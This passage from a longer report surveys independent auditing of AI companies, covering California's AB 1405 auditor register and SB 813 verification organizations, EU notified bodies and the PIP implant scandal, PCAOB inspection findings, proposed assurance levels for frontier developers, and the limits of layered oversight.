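| Registration | Lists who may sell audits, so that the state can strike a firm off | A registered firm may be incompetent |
| Accreditation | A specialist body checks the auditor's staff and methods | It may check procedures and never look at a finished audit |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Bar auditors who own part of the client or built what they audit | Friendship, and hopes of future work |
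| Waiting periods | Delay moves between auditor and client | An unspoken promise of a job later |
| Payment through a third party | Stops the client from withholding the fee | The payer may want a cheap audit |
| Inspection | Someone re-examines finished audits | The inspector may miss the same fault |
| Liability | Makes the auditor pay people whom a bad audit harmed | Those people may never find out |
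| Publication | Lets outsiders question the report | The client may redact the evidence |

An agreement to use outside auditors can leave these questions open. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which large AI companies committed to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the accord does lack these definitions.

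### California's register of AI auditors

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without joining a public register. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs for its AI to comply with state law.

To register, a firm pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and its standard procedure, excluding trade secrets. It doesn't have to pass an exam or submit an earlier audit. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

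Under AB 1405, a registered auditor can't have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't audit a system that it helped to design or run. Its report must describe the audit's limits, including any evidence the auditor could not get. The auditor must also keep its supporting documents for ten years, which would let someone re-examine the work later. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

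The marked-up text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how several rules softened before the bill passed.

| | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the client afterwards | Not within 12 months of completing the audit | No seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job while taking part in the audit |
| Having worked for the client | No audit if the client employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | The same 12 months, but only for people whose job materially involved the subject of the audit |
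| Standard procedure | Enough detail for an outsider to judge whether audits follow recognised standards | References to any standards used, and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| Start date | January 2027 | January 2029 |

Under the enacted rule, someone who finishes an audit on Friday can apply to the client on Monday. The ban on negotiating covers an explicit bargain, such as a job offer in the week before the report is due. It does little about an auditor who writes a lenient report in the hope of an offer, because no negotiation has taken place. A 12-month wait wouldn't have removed that temptation either, but it would have made the reward later and less certain.

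There is a reasonable case for the lighter rule. The largest AI companies employ many of the people who can audit them, and specialists might refuse to audit at all if each audit barred them from working for that company for a year. The earlier version also had to override California's law against non-compete agreements, which protects people's freedom to change jobs. The legislature could have limited the wait to senior posts, as US law does in financial auditing. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

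AB 1405 depends on complaints for enforcement. Anyone can report misconduct, and an auditing firm can't punish employees who do so. The state's Government Operations Agency may then investigate, and it can remove the firm from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. The law doesn't require routine inspections, although the agency can write further regulations. New York City's hiring law, which is also enforced mainly through complaints, is a poor precedent.

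The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids subjecting the same firm to two sets of rules. But those standards don't specify whether an accountant should measure how often an investigation succeeds or how often an honest claimant faces one.

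### State designation under SB 813

AB 1405's companion, SB 813, requires the same agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which have demonstrated that they can assess the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after a misleading report. Each IVO reports yearly on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.

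An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as no part of the fee depends on the result. The company can still choose a different IVO next year, so much of the pressure to give a favorable assessment remains. The law doesn't require companies to hire an IVO, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

Earlier drafts offered companies a strong reason to volunteer. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first draft to deal with AI would have let a company use certification as a defence against liability if its product injured someone. A later draft presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. In the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of"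 the case. Under the two drafts, injured people would have borne much of the loss from a bad certificate, and companies would have had good reason to look for a lenient certifier. The enacted law largely avoids that problem, but it also gives companies less in return for their fee.

BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before it became law. It argued that California was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed auditing. It also feared that courts would treat a missing audit as a sign of negligence, which would make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. BSA's best point is that although the agency has to consider whether applicants have enough expertise, the law sets no minimum experience and doesn't require anyone to have validated their methods. BSA would prefer companies to run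 risk management programmes and write impact assessments, which would mean that organisations deploying AI assessed themselves.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no comparable state register of auditors.

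### Accreditation and the breast implant scandal

Accreditation adds a check before an auditor starts work. ISO/IEC 42006:2025, an international standard, sets competence and impartiality requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for handling AI. A national accreditation body can test a firm against these requirements. The firm's certificate concerns the management system, so the benefits agency could have had excellent procedures for recording and approving risks and still relied on its 40% figure.

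Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies also need approval from a national authority, which assesses, designates and monitors them. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement, and it needs liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability. The European Commission and other member states can object to a designation, and the national authority can later restrict or withdraw it.

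A much older system of notified bodies failed in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Auditors from PIP's notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. They didn't examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. In March 2010, French officials found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

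PIP deceived its auditors, and TÜV Rheinland regarded itself as a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. An auditor could therefore have done everything the rules routinely required and still failed for years to notice that PIP was using the wrong silicone, even though checking its purchase records or testing a single implant might have revealed it.

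The EU tightened its controls in 2013 and replaced the medical device rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years, and experts from other countries help assess the notified bodies themselves. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because notified bodies couldn't handle the work under the stricter system in time. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

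### What inspectors find in financial audits

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), re-examines parts of selected audits of listed companies after they are finished. Congress created the board in 2002, after the fraud at the energy company Enron and the collapse of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board, so an accounting firm can't save money or win favour by choosing its inspector.

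The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The four largest firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These rates count audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the company's accounts were correct. If an auditor declared the benefits model fair after reading only the project team's summary, the audit would be deficient in the same way, even if the model later turned out to be fair.

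The rates don't apply to all audits, because the PCAOB mostly selects audits it considers risky and concentrates on their hardest parts. Changes from year to year may also reflect which firms and topics it chose. Even so, these auditors had licences, detailed standards and two decades of inspections. AI auditors have much less of this, so their early work is unlikely to be better supported.

Inspecting a small sample can still be useful. Suppose a firm completes 20 AI audits a year and three are unsound. An inspector who re-examines two at random has a 28% chance of picking at least one of the three. Inspecting five raises the chance to 60%. If the firm's numbers stay the same each year, an inspector who re-examines two audits a year has an 81% chance of picking at least one unsound audit within five years.

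Inspecting a sample of audits works only if the firm can't predict which ones will be chosen. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and had reworked the files. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG were involved. Inspectors therefore need rules about going to work for the firms they inspect, as much as auditors need rules about going to work for their clients.

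### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes decisions and the models that only its staff use. Each audit would state one of four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What could still escape | Safeguards for independence |
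|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, test logs and staff from several departments | Sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs | Waiting periods, several sources of income, published terms |
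| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Someone other than the company pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Unknown methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

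Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. METR's ten-day evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 would sit near the bottom of this scale. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan.

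The scale makes it harder to pass off a quick test as a thorough audit. But it requires payment by someone other than the company only at level 3 and above. At the levels the paper recommends for now, a company could still choose and pay its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and large customers as possible payers, without choosing between them. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But they care mainly about harm that leads to a claim, and honest people whom the benefits agency investigates seldom sue. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed the limit of any policy. A central fund would be closer to the Gujarat scheme, in which the plants also lost the power to choose their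 auditors. The cost needn't be prohibitive for a large company. An audit priced at $3 million a year would cost a developer just above Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million about 0.6% of its revenue.

Companies can supply evaluators with resources as well as fees. METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's models. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator that receives free credits but no fee might still need the company's help to afford its next investigation.

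### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the law to require much of this work. In a June 2026 essay, he called for a qualified third party to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *SB 813*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), quotes the essay and Anthropic's accompanying proposal. Under that proposal, evaluators would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review. They could criticise the company freely as long as they protected confidential information. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) also calls for placing evaluators inside the companies and giving the government power to block risky training.

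Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so such a law would probably disrupt it less than it would some of its rivals. The law would also prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group that METR helped to found. Under the letter's conditions, AI companies would not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings. The evaluators would keep full editorial control. Each company would host several organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree, which would help readers see how much a conclusion depends on one team's judgement.

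The forum has also written a longer standard for evaluators, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. If that reading is right, California's weakened rule on changing sides is still stricter than the evaluators' own standard, because it covers job negotiations during an audit and some earlier employment.

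The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has described eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as a rule too narrow to change much. CDT's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even perfectly independent auditors would face this difficulty.

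### Objections to compulsory outside audits

There may be too few people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT) also lists skills among the main problems of the UK's audit market, alongside quality, access to information and innovation. Auditors may also have too few clients. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. To meet a 10% limit, a firm whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least ten, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it.

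Mixed teams can help, with an accounting firm checking whether managers followed their own release procedure while specialists test the model. Brundage and colleagues would also let people who recently left an AI company work on narrow technical questions, but not lead the audit. This is a sensible compromise if the audit report names them and their former employer. Waiving the independence rules altogether would produce more audits, but readers would have less reason to trust them.

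Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, especially if one firm audits several rivals. Banks and merging companies already handle this with secure rooms, monitored devices and small teams who can't pass on what they read. It is harder to keep secrets from the public without making the audit less useful, because readers can't check evidence that the company has removed. An oversight body could read the full report and say whether the company removed anything important.

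A clean audit can also make people feel safer than they should. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product while a riskier version with fewer safeguards runs internally. The benefits agency could commission an audit of its ranking that leaves out what happens to payments during investigations. Stating the audit's limits clearly on the front page would help, as would having the opinion expire when the agency retrains the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can't replace internal safety work because internal teams know their systems best. That is a good reason to keep the internal work, but it doesn't show that companies can do without outside assessments.

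The industry may also come to control the system that oversees it. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, but they could steer the standards towards tests that their employers already pass. SB 813 doesn't guarantee a seat for people harmed by AI systems, although the agency can consult consumer and labour groups.

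Cost is a stronger objection for small organisations than for large ones. A $1 million audit would put many start-ups out of business, but most systems don't need that much work. A competent statistician with the pilot data could repeat the calculation behind the benefits model's 2.7 ratio in perhaps a few days. A government could fund small, random re-tests like this for ordinary systems.

### Where the chain of checkers can end

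Inspecting auditors raises the question of who inspects the inspectors. Cost does not prevent adding more layers of inspection. Suppose an audit costs £100,000, an inspector re-examines one audit in ten, and each inspection costs 30% of the original audit. Inspection then adds £3,000 per audit on average. A second layer that checks the inspectors in the same way adds £90, and even an unlimited number of layers would add less than £3,100 in total.

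Extra layers of review also stop helping because people with the same training may all accept the same misleading figure, and each new layer sees less of the original evidence. Officials can also use another checker as an excuse to look less carefully. Some systems have checkers evaluate one another instead of adding another layer, as national accreditation bodies do.

A chain of oversight can reasonably end with a body that the audited organisation can't appoint, pay or dismiss, and whose work other people can see and challenge. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB and answers to Congress. The New York State Comptroller repeated New York City's checks of hiring audits and published a very different result. The city could reply in public and anyone could compare the two accounts, so nobody had to inspect the Comptroller first.

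The benefits agency could have a fairly short chain of oversight. The statistician would review every high-risk model. An outside firm, chosen and paid by another public body, would repeat a few of those reviews without warning. A national auditor would inspect some of the firm's work and report to parliament. Claimants could appeal to a tribunal independent of them all. Random checks of claims that the model didn't flag would continue to provide evidence about whether the auditors were right.

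Auditors of frontier developers are harder to judge because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which auditor was wrong. Near misses and deliberately planted faults provide some evidence of how well auditors perform. Governments would also have to rely more on several evaluators who can disagree in public, and on enough published evidence for outsiders to notice what all the evaluators missed.
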